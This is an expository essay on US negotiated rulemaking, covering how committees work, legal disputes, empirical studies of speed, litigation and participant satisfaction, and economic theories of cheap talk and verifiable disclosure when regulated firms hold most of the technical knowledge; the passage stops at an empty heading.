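# Negotiated rulemaking with regulated firms that hold most of the technical knowledge

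## How a negotiated rulemaking committee works

Negotiated rulemaking, which lawyers often call "reg neg", is a procedure in which a US federal agency and representatives of the people a rule will affect try to agree on the rule's text before the agency puts it out for public comment. The agency sits on the committee with the firms it regulates and, usually, some of those firms' critics, such as unions or environmental groups. Congress passed a statute for the procedure, the Negotiated Rulemaking Act, in 1990. After the negotiation, the agency still follows the ordinary American process for making a regulation, called notice and comment, in which it publishes a proposed rule, takes written comments from the public and issues a final rule.

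In the 1980s the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) negotiated a rule on asbestos in school buildings. The committee included representatives of teachers, school administrators, state attorneys general and the Safe Buildings Alliance, a group of former manufacturers of asbestos building products. The final rule relied on professional judgment, and the manufacturers sued. They argued that it would push schools into removing material unnecessarily, and they wanted a more objective standard, for instance one based on monitoring the air. Several other committee members took the EPA's side in court, and in May 1988 the judges upheld the rule. (The account comes from ACUS's *Negotiated Rulemaking Act*, a guide to the statute by the Administrative Conference of the United States, or ACUS, a federal agency that recommends improvements in how other agencies work.)

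Air monitoring may well have been the better test, but the manufacturers would also have favoured it if it simply detected fewer hazards, and a teachers' union has no easy way to tell the difference. Part of the problem is information asymmetry, in which one party knows facts relevant to the decision that the others cannot check. The rest is distrust, meaning here the belief that a firm would make the same claim whether or not it were true. A committee can work despite information asymmetry as long as the other members believe what the better-informed member tells them.

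### What the firms usually know best

Regulated firms tend to know more than outsiders about compliance costs, how well controls perform, and how to measure that performance. It helps to consider these separately, because outsiders can check some much more easily than others.

A regulated firm may hold cost information that negotiators need to find a deal. *Negotiating Regulations* (Harter, 1982), the lawyer Philip Harter's founding article on the subject, includes a dispute in which the EPA wanted a paper mill in Berlin, New Hampshire, to refit its old boilers at great expense. The two sides settled on a new boiler, which satisfied the EPA and lowered the mill's running costs. An outsider can ask a boiler maker for a quote, but to see that such a deal exists, somebody also has to know what the old boilers cost to run, and that figure is in the mill's accounts.

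It is harder for outsiders to check how well controls perform. A filter or an engine may do much less in daily use than it was designed to do, and the firm that runs it finds out first. In a 1973 case that Harter cites, International Harvester had evidence that no available technology could meet an EPA standard. The court sent the standard back to the agency and told it to explain why its predictions and methods were reliable enough to reject that evidence.

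The asbestos manufacturers were fighting over measurement. Whoever picks the test also decides what counts as evidence that a control works, and so, indirectly, how much a firm has to spend. An outsider who does not know the instruments may not notice that the choice of test has these effects.

In its findings, reprinted with *The Negotiated Rulemaking Act of 1996* (U.S. Congress, 1996), Congress complained that adversarial rulemaking deprives everyone of the parties' "shared information, knowledge, expertise, and technical abilities", which would include the firms' technical knowledge. But the Act gives a committee no power to make a firm disclose anything, so a firm shares information only when it expects to gain by it.

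### Where the procedure came from

Peter Schuck, a Yale law professor and former federal health official, proposed negotiated rulemaking in 1979. In *Litigation Bargaining Regulation*, he acknowledged that the adversarial process sharpens the issues, because the people a decision affects are the most likely to know what information bears on it. He thought bargaining could keep most of that benefit without the costs of litigation. As Schuck and Kochevar (2014) recall in *Reg Neg Redux*, the agency would set the policy limits, try to give every legitimate interest a chance to take part, and keep the final decision.

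Harter turned this into a working procedure in a report for ACUS, which adopted much of it as a recommendation in June 1982. ACUS's *Procedures for Negotiating Proposed Regulations* (1982) says that participants in ordinary rulemaking had come to treat each other as opponents in a coming lawsuit, so they took extreme positions and withheld information.

By the end of 1985 agencies had used the procedure four times. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) negotiated limits on pilots' flying hours, to replace a rule so complicated that it had generated over 1,000 pages of interpretation. The EPA held separate negotiations on penalties for truck engines that fail emission limits and on the terms of emergency exemptions from pesticide rules. All three efforts ended in substantial agreement. The fourth, on an Occupational Safety and Health Administration rule about workers' exposure to benzene,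 failed. It brought together four industries and four unions after nearly ten years of rulemaking and a Supreme Court case. ACUS drew lessons from the four efforts in a second recommendation that December. Congress passed the Act in 1990 for an initial six years and made it permanent in 1996, but agencies now rarely use the procedure.

### The steps, in order

The head of the agency decides whether to start. Section 563 of title 5 of the U.S. Code lists seven things to consider:

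- whether there is a need for a rule;
- whether the rule will significantly affect only a limited number of identifiable interests;
- whether a balanced committee is reasonably likely to come together, with members who can represent those interests and will negotiate in good faith;
- whether that committee is reasonably likely to reach consensus within a fixed period;
- whether the agency can negotiate without unreasonably delaying the rule;
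- whether the agency has the resources, including technical assistance, and will commit them;
- whether the agency will use the consensus as the basis of its proposed rule, as far as its legal obligations allow.

An "interest" here means several parties who share a point of view or are likely to be affected in similar ways. The agency head must consider the seven points but does not have to be satisfied on every one.

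The agency may hire a convener, a neutral person who identifies who is affected and whether agreement is likely, to help it decide whether to negotiate. *The Role of Courts In Regulatory Negotiation* (Harter, 1986) describes the method. The convener asks the agency whom the rule would affect and which issues matter, then asks the same questions of the people the agency named, and continues until the major parties have been identified. Neutrality matters because a party is unlikely to confide its concerns to someone who might repeat them to the other side.

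The convener also helps each party work out whether negotiating is in its interest, which depends on what it expects to get if the committee fails to agree (its outside option). ACUS's *Procedures for Negotiating Proposed Regulations* (1985) says that talks are unlikely to succeed unless every participant, including the agency, expects a negotiated rule to be better for it than the rule it would otherwise get. ACUS therefore advised each agency to be honest with the parties about what the agency would realistically do without an agreement.

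If the agency goes ahead, it publishes a notice in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, and where appropriate in trade publications. The notice describes the subject of the rule, the interests the agency thinks it will affect, the proposed committee members, and a schedule. Anyone who expects the rule to affect them significantly and thinks none of the proposed members would represent them has at least 30 days to apply for a seat or nominate someone. Applicants must show that they have authority to represent others, promise in writing to negotiate in good faith, and explain why the proposed members would not adequately represent their interests. The agency decides who gets a seat. If it decides at this point not to form a committee, it must publish its reasons.

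A committee should normally have no more than 25 members, though the agency head may allow more to make it workable or balanced. ACUS originally suggested about 15, with no interest holding more than a third of the seats, but Congress left the one-third cap out of the statute. At least one member must represent the agency, with the same rights and duties as the other members, even though the agency will write the final rule. In 2017 ACUS advised agencies to send someone senior enough to speak for them and to state at the start which options the law or settled policy rules out.

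A facilitator chairs the meetings, keeps the minutes and helps the members negotiate, but has no power to decide anything. The agency nominates the facilitator, and the committee must approve the choice by consensus. If the committee rejects every nominee, it picks its own. Nobody who represents the agency on substantive issues may serve as facilitator. Meetings are generally open to the public, though members can caucus in private. Open meetings conflict with the need to protect trade secrets, and ACUS suggested in 1985 that the parties consider having a neutral outsider receive confidential data, evaluate it and report back, but the Act has no provision for this.

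The committee's goal is consensus, which by default means that every interest on the committee concurs, but the members may agree on another definition. *Negotiated Rulemaking*, a Congressional Research Service briefing (Carey 2021), gives two examples. A committee on Medicare payments to hospices defined consensus as all members being able to live with the agreement as a whole, even if they disliked parts of it. A committee on accessible aircraft lavatories defined it as no more than two negative votes in each issue area.

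The default consensus rule matters a good deal when one side knows more. Harter argued in 1986 that each party keeps the power it came with because nobody can be outvoted, and he thought most parties would not have come otherwise. A union that cannot check a firm's figures can still refuse to sign, as can the firm. But because consensus is required among interests rather than individual companies, a single company can dissent without blocking an agreement that its industry as a whole accepts.

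Committees also choose whether a partial agreement has any effect if they cannot agree on a complete rule. The FAA group could not agree on a complete rule, so it told the agency roughly what each member could accept and let the agency draft within that range. The benzene group treated its rule as a single package, so when the talks failed, no member was committed to any part of it.

If the committee reaches consensus, it sends the agency a report containing the proposed rule. If it doesn't, it may still report the points it agreed on. Any member may attach further material to the report. The agency then publishes a proposed rule and takes comments as it would for any other regulation. ACUS originally proposed that the agency publish the negotiated text or explain why it had not, and let the committee see the comments in case it wanted to revise its advice.

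### What a consensus is worth in law

A consensus does not bind the agency. The seventh consideration on the list is the agency's willingness to use the committee's text, but the Act does not require the agency to use it. In *USA Group Loan Services v. Riley* (1996), companies that service student loans tried to hold the Department of Education to an official's promise that it would abide by the committee's consensus unless it had compelling reasons to depart from it. Judge Richard Posner held the promise unenforceable, in a passage that Schuck and Kochevar reproduce. He read the Act as creating a round of consultation, not a contract. If the agency were already bound, he reasoned, the public's comments would be irrelevant, and every negotiation would nullify the notice and comment that followed.

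Posner relied on *Natural Resources Defense Council v. EPA*, a 1988 decision of the federal appeals court in Washington that predates the Act. Schuck and Kochevar cite it for the same proposition, that negotiated rules have the same legal status as any others. Posner also disliked the promise itself, which sounded to him like "an abdication of regulatory authority to the regulated". He linked it to the theory of capture, in which firms control the decisions of the agency that regulates them. Firms can capture an agency through the information it depends on, without anyone making a promise.

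In section 570, Congress barred courts from giving a negotiated rule more deference than one an agency wrote alone, and according to ACUS's guide, courts have uniformly followed that. By contrast, Harter had argued in 1986 that courts should be slow to second-guess a rule that a wide range of interests had signed, and should hold challengers to a somewhat higher burden.

The committee's agreement still carries practical weight. Carey thinks an agency is unlikely to propose something different once a committee has agreed. The parties also have a reason to keep to the agreement, even though a representative's signature does not bind the members of the group they represent. Harter argued that if one side abandons the agreement, the others probably will too, and everyone will face an uncertain outcome instead of a known one.

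The law professor William Funk thought this practical weight was exactly the danger. He had studied the EPA's negotiated standards for woodstoves and concluded that the participants used data and scientific analysis as bargaining chips, after which the agency presented the bargain to the public as reasoned judgment. Schuck and Kochevar reply that notice and comment and judicial review still follow, so a negotiated rule cannot come out worse than an ordinary one. That is persuasive where commenters and judges can get at the facts independently. It is weaker where only the firms hold them, since a bad bargain with a plausible explanation could then pass both checks. (The ordinary procedure has the same weakness, to be fair to them.)

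Private standards bodies also write technical requirements by consensus among producers, users and others, but no agency has to take part. Their standards are voluntary until a law, regulation or contract adopts them. A code of practice usually describes ways for firms to meet existing duties, whereas a negotiated rule creates binding duties once the agency issues the final version.

### Harter's conditions and the statute's

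Harter thought negotiation suited only some rules. His 1982 article lists nine conditions that make success more likely, though he insisted that talks could work even if some were not met. Congress adopted fewer than half of these conditions.

| Harter's condition (1982) | Nearest match in section 563 |
|---|---|
| No party can get its way alone | None; "balanced representation" concerns seats, not power |
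| A limited number of parties | A limited number of identifiable interests |
| Issues mature enough to decide | None directly |
| A decision is coming anyway, preferably soon | Partly: a need for a rule, and a fixed period for the talks |
| Every party can end up better off | None |
| No one has to compromise fundamental values | None |
| Several issues to trade against each other | None |
| Research will not determine the outcome | None |
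| The agency will act on the agreement | The agency will use the consensus as far as the law allows |

The statute adds conditions an administrator would worry about, such as good faith, delay and resources. Most of the conditions it leaves out concern the bargain itself, namely who has power, what there is to trade, and what the parties know. An agency head could probably consider these when deciding whether consensus is "reasonably likely", but the statute doesn't require it.

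Of the omitted conditions, the one on research matters most for firms with private knowledge. "Information is clearly a form of power," Harter wrote under that heading, and a party that controls information bearing directly on a rule has much more control over the result. ACUS had already left this condition out of its 1982 list, unless one reads it into the requirement that issues be "mature and ripe for decision".

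Harter held, with qualifications, that negotiation suits questions that research alone will not settle. He expected talks to fail when a rule needed fundamental research whose findings were in serious doubt and would also dictate the rule, because a party may then prefer to stay free to attack the study. He saw no such obstacle where research leaves choices open. Knowing how a chemical harms people, for example, does not settle how strictly to limit exposure or by what means.

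He also acknowledged that parties might sometimes bind themselves to findings nobody could predict. In a dispute over dredging near wetlands, both sides agreed to accept the results of a forthcoming study of whether the eelgrass would survive. One side knew it could not win if the study found harm, and the other knew it would drop its objection if the study found none. This is close to joint fact-finding, in which opposing parties agree on a study's questions, methods and analysts before anyone knows the results. A staged rule applies a similar idea to regulation by setting requirements now and specifying how later evidence will change them. The dredging parties had an easier task than many committees because neither side knew what the study would find. A firm that already has the data may be able to guess the results of a joint study and use that guess to decide whether to agree to one.

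## What studies of past committees found

Harter's 1982 conditions were predictions, because no agency had yet run a committee of this kind. By the mid-1990s, agencies had finished enough negotiated rules for researchers to check them. Supporters in Congress by then mainly promised that negotiated rules would come out sooner and that fewer people would sue over them. *Assessing Consensus* (Coglianese 1997) tested both claims. Cornelius Kerwin and Laura Langbein instead interviewed committee members about what they had learned and what they thought of the result. Coglianese came away sceptical of negotiated rulemaking, while Langbein came to advocate it, and much of the later argument is about which of them measured the right thing.

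### How often committees agreed

Coglianese searched the Federal Register and lists kept by the Administrative Conference of the United States for every negotiated rulemaking that a federal agency had announced by the end of 1996. He found 67, from 17 agencies. Thirty-five had produced a final rule and 19 were still pending. Agencies had abandoned the other 13 by never starting the talks, dissolving the committee before it had sought even a limited agreement, or dropping the rule. Agencies issued about 47,600 final rules between 1983 and 1996, so the 35 negotiated ones made up 0.07%.

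These figures do not measure how often committees reached agreement. The 35 include rules that an agency had to finish by itself after talks broke down, such as the benzene rule, and an EPA rule on protecting farmworkers from pesticides, where one party walked out. Kerwin and Langbein classed seven of the eight EPA negotiations they studied as successes, but Coglianese could not tell how they had picked the eight. Kerwin and Langbein had also dropped the farmworker negotiation because they had trouble finding people to interview, so seven in eight is probably too high a success rate even for the EPA.

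"Agreement" also meant different things on different committees. *Regulatory Negotiation and the Legitimacy Benefit* (Freeman and Langbein, 2000) reports that 52% of interviewees said consensus had meant unanimity, while 36% described something looser, such as a text everyone could live with. Members did much of the work in informal talks away from the main table, and more than nine in ten said the results of such talks had ended up in the rule. Several said that the longer they worked together, the more they wanted the negotiation to succeed.

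### Speed

The best-known evidence that negotiation saves time is Kerwin and Scott Furlong's 1992 study of 150 rules that the EPA began between October 1986 and September 1989. These were roughly the most substantial 15% of the agency's rules. Four negotiated rules from the same period took 11 months less, on average, than the whole set, but Coglianese noticed that the medians were almost identical. He then timed all 12 of the EPA's completed negotiated rules, and repeated the calculation with three unfinished ones added, as if the EPA had issued them at the end of 1996.

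| EPA rules | Number | Mean days | Median days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kerwin and Furlong's full sample | 150 | 1,108 | 872 |
| Kerwin and Furlong's negotiated rules | 4 | 778 | 868 |
| All completed negotiated rules (Coglianese) | 12 | 1,013 | 777 |
| The same, plus the three unfinished | 15 | 1,129 | 1,104 |

Kerwin and Furlong measured each rulemaking from the opening of the EPA's internal file, which happens before the agency publishes anything, whereas Coglianese started from the public notice that the EPA intended to form a committee. For the four rules that both studies cover, Coglianese's method gives a figure about four months shorter. If the gap is similar for the other eight rules, the three-month saving in the third row disappears.

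Harter called these findings "meaningless" in 1997 and returned to the attack in *Assessing the Assessors* (2000). As Freeman and Langbein summarize it, he argued that Coglianese had the start and end dates wrong and had counted an abandoned negotiation as a completed one. With consistent dates and no abandoned negotiations, Harter said, the procedure cut the EPA's time by about 32%. (Coglianese published a response in 2001, but he had met several of the objections in the original article.)

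The complaint about dates looks weak, at least in its 1997 form. Harter had suggested that Coglianese counted time from early notices that agencies published before they decided to negotiate. Coglianese answered that he had counted only from when an agency announced its plan to negotiate, which matches his description of the method.

The complaint about failed negotiations has more merit, because two of the 12 rules in Coglianese's EPA average account for most of the disagreement. The farmworker rule took 2,528 days, and removing it alone lowers the average from 1,013 days to 876. A rule on leaks from chemical plants took 1,823 days, partly because Congress amended the Clean Air Act in the meantime. Removing both rules lowers the average to 781 days, about 30% below Kerwin and Furlong's.

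Whether to exclude the failures from the average depends on the question. An agency deciding whether to negotiate doesn't know that its committee will succeed, so for that decision the average should include them. Coglianese pointed out that new legislation delays ordinary rules too. Harter's 32% is closer to an estimate of the time saved when negotiation works, which isn't the saving an agency should expect when it starts.

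Calendar time also doesn't measure how much work a rule took. An early EPA review found that the managers who negotiated for the agency spent far more time on a negotiated rule than on an ordinary one. In its review of its first seven negotiations, the EPA calculated that it had spent about half the usual time and money on collecting and analysing data and answering comments, but it conceded that the evidence on net savings was inconclusive.

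### Lawsuits

Between 1987 and 1991 the EPA issued 1,568 rules and faced 411 cases in the appeals courts, a rate of 26%. Officials and scholars had repeated for years that 80% of EPA rules ended up in court, and members of Congress cited that figure in support of the 1990 Act. Coglianese traced it to speeches by William Ruckelshaus, a former head of the EPA, and found that it was not based on any analysis. For a closer comparison with negotiated rules, Coglianese examined 220 significant national rules under the Clean Air Act and the main hazardous-waste statute. Challengers had gone to court over 77 of these, or 35%, and over six of the EPA's 12 negotiated rules.

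Half of the 12 negotiated rules were challenged, compared with 35% of the others, but with so few rules the difference could easily be luck. If each negotiated rule had the same 35% risk, independently, six or more of the 12 would still be challenged about one time in five. The difference therefore does not show that negotiation provokes lawsuits. The Clinton administration's National Performance Review had claimed that negotiation brought the rate down to 20%. At that rate, six or more challenges would occur only about one time in fifty, so a reduction that large looks unlikely for the rules the EPA chose to negotiate.

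The committee on cleaner-burning gasoline reached what a trade report called a "nearly litigation-proof agreement". Within ten days of the final rule, Texaco and the American Petroleum Institute, which had taken part in the negotiation, both sued. They objected that the EPA would publish each refiner's baseline standard, which they wanted kept confidential. In the settlement, the EPA agreed to release only part of the information.

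In the chemical-leaks negotiation, the industry overlooked how the rule would affect its compressors and raised the issue only when it sued. An EPA official told Coglianese that he had known about the oversight during the talks.

Harter's other main objection in 2000 was that none of the challenged rules matched the consensus text, so either the EPA's departures from that text or parts of the rules outside the agreement must have provoked the suits. The wood furniture rule is a problem for this argument because the challengers attacked something the committee had agreed on. Environmental groups on the committee feared that furniture makers would switch to other hazardous chemicals, so the members agreed to list some chemicals as "of potential concern". Three chemical trade associations that had no seat on the committee then sued over the list.

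A narrower version of the objection still holds, since there is little sign that parties went back on points they had settled. By Coglianese's own account, participants sued when they thought the final rule departed from the agreement or contained provisions the agreement had not covered. The asbestos manufacturers' association came closest to an exception when it sued after signing the committee's limited consensus statement.

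A petition can also be a way to continue bargaining. The American Water Works Association, which had sat on a drinking water committee, sued over the tests and timetable in a rule for collecting data, then dropped the suit a few months later to continue the dispute in talks. Only two of the six challenges reached a judgment. The court upheld the asbestos rule entirely and sent back one part of a rule on injecting hazardous waste underground. Most challenges to ordinary EPA rules also end without a judgment.

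### Learning, scientific quality and satisfaction

Kerwin and Langbein's interviews bear more directly on whether a committee can work when the firms know more than everyone else. Speed and lawsuits are easy to count but have little to do with that question. Kerwin and Langbein first interviewed 101 participants in the eight EPA negotiations by telephone. In a second phase, they interviewed about 50 participants in six ordinary EPA rulemakings, which they had matched to the negotiated ones by period, statute, subject, complexity, depth of disagreement and effect on the parties. They asked both groups the same questions and did not ask anyone to compare the two procedures.

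When asked what they had learned, participants in the negotiations most often mentioned other parties' positions and the reasons for them (30% of mentions), followed by technical or scientific aspects of the rule (21%). They named other participants as the source in 45% of mentions, nearly four times as often as they named the EPA. Schuck and Kochevar report that in Langbein and Kerwin's comparison, published in 2000, people who had negotiated were significantly more satisfied on average than participants in ordinary rulemaking, rated the scientific analysis higher, and were more likely to treat one another as a source of information.

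The interviews show that participants shared technical knowledge with each other, and they seem to have shared more than in ordinary rulemaking. This contradicts the legal scholar Susan Rose-Ackerman, who claimed in 1994 that negotiation "does not help parties acquire technical or scientific information". Schuck and Kochevar note that she cited no empirical evidence.

The interviews cannot show whether the information was true, or whether the people who received it could have checked it. A participant who believed a misleading figure from a trade association would also report having learned something. Langbein and Kerwin's measure of scientific quality has the same limitation, because it relies on participants' opinions. On a committee where some participants have much less technical knowledge than others, those participants are poorly placed to judge scientific quality.

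In the answers about missing information, about 60% of the mentions concerned necessary information, most often technical or scientific, that never became available during the talks. The most common explanation, at 31%, was that someone had the information but had not shared it, compared with 23% for expense and 20% for the information being unavailable. No environmental representative reported having all the information they needed, compared with 70% of the mentions from business. Several participants said they struggled to absorb the technical material they did receive.

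Freeman and Langbein claim in a heading that the parties resolved nearly 80% of disputes by presenting objective data. The figure beneath the heading also includes issues that the parties "successfully negotiated", so it doesn't separate disputes where evidence changed someone's mind from those where the parties compromised.

Participants still liked the procedure, giving it an average rating of 2.1 on a scale from −5 to +5. When asked what they liked about it, they mentioned learning most often. Small businesses were the exception, rating it 2.5 points lower than EPA staff did after Kerwin and Langbein controlled for other differences.

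In Langbein and Kerwin's comparison, participants in negotiations spent nearly twice as much, relative to their resources, as participants in ordinary rulemakings. Participants in the eight negotiations spent an average of 26% of their available resources. Environmental groups reported spending 50% and states 12%, though the differences between groups were not statistically significant. Big businesses spent an average of $432,000 on research and information alone, while states spent an average of $2,260.

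Higher satisfaction at a higher price need not leave anyone better off overall. Coglianese quotes a 1997 draft of the second phase in which 85% of those who had negotiated, and 76% of those in ordinary rulemakings, said that their benefits at least equalled their costs. The difference was not statistically significant. Freeman and Langbein reply that legitimacy, by which they mean how acceptable a rule is to the people involved in making it, should count for at least as much as time and cost. (Langbein co-wrote both works, and the EPA supported the research for the second.)

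### The fall in use

Agencies created fewer negotiated rulemaking committees after the 1990s. Jeffrey Lubbers, a former research director of the Administrative Conference of the United States, counted 63 committees created from 1991 to 1999 and 22 from 2000 to 2007. Schuck and Kochevar extended his count and found 13 announcements of new negotiations between December 2007 and April 2013, or about 2.4 a year.

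The last step of that decline is doubtful because one of the 13 announcements led to five committees and another to two. Counted by committee, the rate was about 3.3 a year, slightly more than in Lubbers's second period. The fall in voluntary use is much clearer. Statutes required 23 of the 63 committees in the 1990s and 15 of the 22 in the next eight years. Of the 13 later announcements, 11 were compulsory (ten under statutes and one under an agreement with the Osage Nation). Agencies therefore chose to negotiate 40 times in the 1990s, seven times in the next eight years, and twice in the five years after that.

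Lubbers blamed the loss of the procedure's main champion, ACUS, which Congress stopped funding in 1995 and which did not return until 2010. Lubbers also pointed to committees' higher initial cost compared with notice and comment, weaker academic support, and little help from the White House office that reviews regulations. Agencies could also get much of the information they wanted from public meetings and workshops, though Lubbers thought these less likely to produce a text that everyone accepted.

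Compulsory committees may not be a fair test of negotiated rulemaking. Schuck and Kochevar describe those that Congress required under the No Child Left Behind Act, the 2002 overhaul of federal schools policy. Negotiators had to represent "business interests" and students of every kind on a subject that touches deeply held beliefs. Four non-profit groups and a parent sued over the choice of members. Schuck and Kochevar saw the process as a political conversation that offered little to bargain over.

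The relicensing of four dams in Maine between 1994 and 1997 is cited as a successful example, although it was not strictly a rulemaking but followed similar steps. International Paper, which owned the dams, met repeatedly with environmental groups and with state and federal regulators, and they compiled data together. The company made specific concessions on looking after the land around the dams, and the parties finished in what seems to have been record time. Ragnar Löfstedt, who studied the case, thought it also helped rebuild public trust in the company.

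The few agencies that still chose to negotiate sometimes had reasons that apply when an industry knows more than its regulator. In a 2012 report on certifying commercial heating, cooling and refrigeration equipment, the Department of Energy preferred negotiation because the technical issues were complex and negotiating might repair its strained relationship with the industry.

### People outside the room

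A rule may be bad for people outside the committee even if the committee agreed quickly, nobody sued, and every member was satisfied. Coglianese made this point in later work on satisfaction as a measure of success. He argued that participants may not represent the public, and that a procedure designed to please them could serve everyone else poorly. He wanted evaluators to ask whether another procedure would have served the public's collective interests better.

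Funk's charge that woodstove negotiators had used data as bargaining chips was part of a broader argument about what makes a rule legitimate. An agency is supposed to work out what the law and the evidence require. In a negotiation, he thought, the law only sets limits on the bargaining, the agency becomes one participant among several, and "the facts don't matter as long as everyone is happy". Posner's remark about capture expressed a similar fear.

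Schuck and Kochevar think Funk is comparing negotiation with an ideal. They argue that interest groups trade favours in ordinary rulemaking too, and that agencies use technical justifications to hide the trades, so a committee at least lets the public see which parties have influence. They add that Posner's ruling is an example of a court policing a negotiated rule. In answer to Coglianese, they doubt that anyone can define the public interest precisely enough to judge rules by it.

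The interviews partly support them. Participants perceived disproportionate influence about as often in ordinary rulemakings as in negotiated ones, and found the EPA equally responsive to them in both. Negotiated rules also drew critical public comments, which suggests that the later stages were still open to outsiders. The claim about transparency is weaker, because much of the bargaining took place informally and sometimes in secret. One participant believed that the EPA and the major interests had fixed the deal before the committee met.

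All of these witnesses were insiders, however, and the wood furniture rule shows what insiders could miss. The coatings industry was not using the chemicals on the disputed list, so the members could satisfy the environmental groups at little immediate cost to themselves, while the makers of those chemicals bore the consequences. The list may have been sensible, but no one on the committee had much reason to argue against it.

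The gasoline rule affected far more people. After the new fuel went on sale, drivers blamed headaches and dizziness on MTBE, an additive refiners used to meet the standard. By 1997 newspapers were reporting MTBE in groundwater. Ordinary rulemaking might also have missed these problems, and Congress had already required oxygenated fuel. But the fact that the car, oil and renewable-fuel industries and environmental groups had agreed was no evidence that the fuel would be safe for people who drank the water.

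### What selection effects rule out

Agencies did not pick rules for negotiation at random, which limits every comparison above. If the EPA negotiated its hardest rules, finishing them in the usual time would be an achievement that Coglianese's figures would not show. He argued that, if anything, the EPA tended to negotiate easier rules. The EPA classed 33% of its negotiated rules as major, only slightly more than the 29% in Kerwin and Furlong's sample. An earlier EPA report had described its negotiated rules as "second-tier", meaning that they affected how a programme ran rather than how it was structured. The statute also encourages agencies to negotiate rules with few affected interests and little risk of delay.

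That reasonably answers the charge that he biased the comparison against negotiation, but his figures still don't measure cause and effect. Rules are labeled "major" for their importance and cost, and a minor rule can still lead to a bitter dispute.

Kerwin and Langbein could match rules on complexity and depth of disagreement, but not easily on whether the parties were ready to negotiate with one another, which is part of what a convener screens for. Participants also chose to join, so the ratings exclude groups that refused, such as the Citizens Coal Council, which turned down an invitation in 1994. Of the environmental representatives interviewed, 42% said the decision to join had been difficult, compared with 23% of business representatives.

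The studies therefore can't be used to estimate how often negotiation would succeed on rules that agencies chose not to negotiate. Participants' satisfaction is a poor guide to what people who stayed out would have thought, and the EPA's experience in the 1980s and 1990s may not apply to an industry whose critics have never dealt with it before. The samples probably include few disputes in which the firms hold most of the facts and nobody believes them, because a competent convener would have advised the agency against negotiating many such disputes.

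## Why private knowledge and distrust block agreement

Few disputes of that kind are on record, so expectations about them rest mostly on economic theory, whose predictions depend heavily on whether listeners can check what they hear. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* sorts most theoretical work on direct communication into two categories. Some economists assume that an informed party can say anything and nobody can test it. Others assume that listeners can verify whatever it reports, so it can keep quiet but cannot lie. Both assumptions usually apply to a regulated firm, because it can document some of its claims but not others.

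### Claims nobody can check

In an invented example, a new control will cost a firm either 20 or 80, and the rest of the committee considers the two equally likely. (The later rulemaking examples also use invented numbers.) The firm gains if the committee believes 80, because the committee will then write a looser rule. The firm will therefore say 80 whichever cost is true. Since the committee would hear "80" either way, the claim gives it no reason to change the odds, and its estimate of the average cost stays at 50.

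Economists call this kind of claim cheap talk because it costs nothing to make. The honest high-cost firm suffers most, since the committee writes a rule for a cost of 50 and the firm cannot convince the committee that its own cost is higher. This can happen even when nobody on the committee is hostile or unreasonable.

The firm in this example always wants the committee to believe the highest possible figure. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, allowed for milder conflicts. They looked for equilibria, meaning situations in which each party does the best it can given what the other is doing, and found that the informed party reports, in effect, only which of several ranges the true figure lies in. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in a *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found mistakes in the proof that such equilibria exist and supplied a correct one. The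 theorem stands.)

To see why ranges work where exact figures fail, suppose the cost could be anything from 0 to 100, and the firm wants the committee to act as if it were 10 higher than it is. If the committee believed exact figures, the firm would add 10. If the committee then subtracted 10, the firm would add 20, and so on. But the firm can credibly say "below 30" or "above 30", which the committee would treat as 15 or 65, the midpoints of the two ranges. A firm whose cost is 20 would like the committee to assume 30, which is closer to 15 than to 65, so it truthfully says "below 30". The cutoff is 30 because a firm with that cost would like the committee to assume 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65.

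The firm could credibly distinguish three ranges if it wanted the committee to overshoot by only 5, but it could convey nothing if it wanted an overshoot of 25 or more. Crawford and Sobel prove a general version of this, in which the listener does better as the two parties' preferences become more similar.

Plain conversation may therefore be enough for some of a committee's questions. Once a firm and an agency have agreed how strict a rule should be, both probably want the simpler of two equivalent tests, so the agency can take the firm's word on which is simpler. Their interests differ much more on compliance costs.

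### Evidence others can check

Suppose the firm whose cost is 80 can prove it by opening its accounts. It will, because the committee would otherwise assume a lower cost. The low-cost firm cannot prove a high cost, so it stays silent, and the committee infers a cost of 20. The committee learns the truth in both cases, even though both firms want a loose rule.

The reasoning takes more steps when there are more possible costs. If the cost could be 20, 40, 60 or 80, all equally likely, a committee that learned nothing would assume 50. Firms at 60 and 80 therefore gain by proving their costs. Once they do, a silent firm must be at 20 or 40, so the committee assumes 30, and a firm at 40 now gains by proving its cost too. Only a firm at 20 gains nothing by doing so. Economists call this process unravelling.

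Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of a seller with a box that holds up to 100 apples. If the seller does not say how many are inside, a buyer can conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with even three apples would have said "at least three". By the same logic, a seller who says "at least six" has exactly six. Grossman found that even a seller whom the buyers would never meet again, and who therefore has the most to gain by misleading them, would disclose everything.

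Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for what he called persuasion games, in which an interested party, such as a salesman or a regulated firm, chooses which data to show a decision-maker. The decision-maker's best policy is extreme scepticism, which means assuming the worst about anything the interested party leaves out. The interested party's best response is to disclose everything.

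Unravelling depends on conditions that a committee often can't meet. Grossman's buyers know how many apples the box could hold and that the seller has counted them. Milgrom acknowledged that his buyer can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", which he called an extreme form of the idea. In the chemical-leaks negotiation, industry drew no conclusion from the EPA official's silence about its compressors because it did not know there was anything to ask about.

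The listener also has to understand the evidence. Grossman gives the example of a doctor who would need to put a patient through years of medical training to explain his contribution to the study of ulcers. The doctor could quickly say "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world", but nobody could verify it. Similarly, a union may lack the training to understand several binders of emissions data from a manufacturer.

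Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, found in theory that the value of having opposing parties expose each other's omissions depends on the decision-maker. A sophisticated decision-maker who knows which variables matter and what each party wants may not need competing parties. For a less capable one, competition is not generally enough, though it can help if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. Their analysis concerns parties that can supply verifiable information. On many committees, the advocates' interests oppose the firms' quite strongly, but the advocates have no data of their own. Seating another manufacturer who also wants a loose rule would add little.

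Grossman suggested another solution when nobody can verify quality. Buyers can't easily check how well a car is built, but they can see whether it breaks down, so a seller can offer a warranty against breakdowns. Buyers will suspect poor quality if the seller offers less than a full warranty. A firm that says its filter will last could similarly agree to pay a penalty if the filter fails. However, Grossman assumed that the chance of failure depends only on the seller's quality. A filter might also fail because the operator burned dirty fuel, so a firm with an excellent filter could reasonably refuse to accept the penalty.

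### When silence is ambiguous

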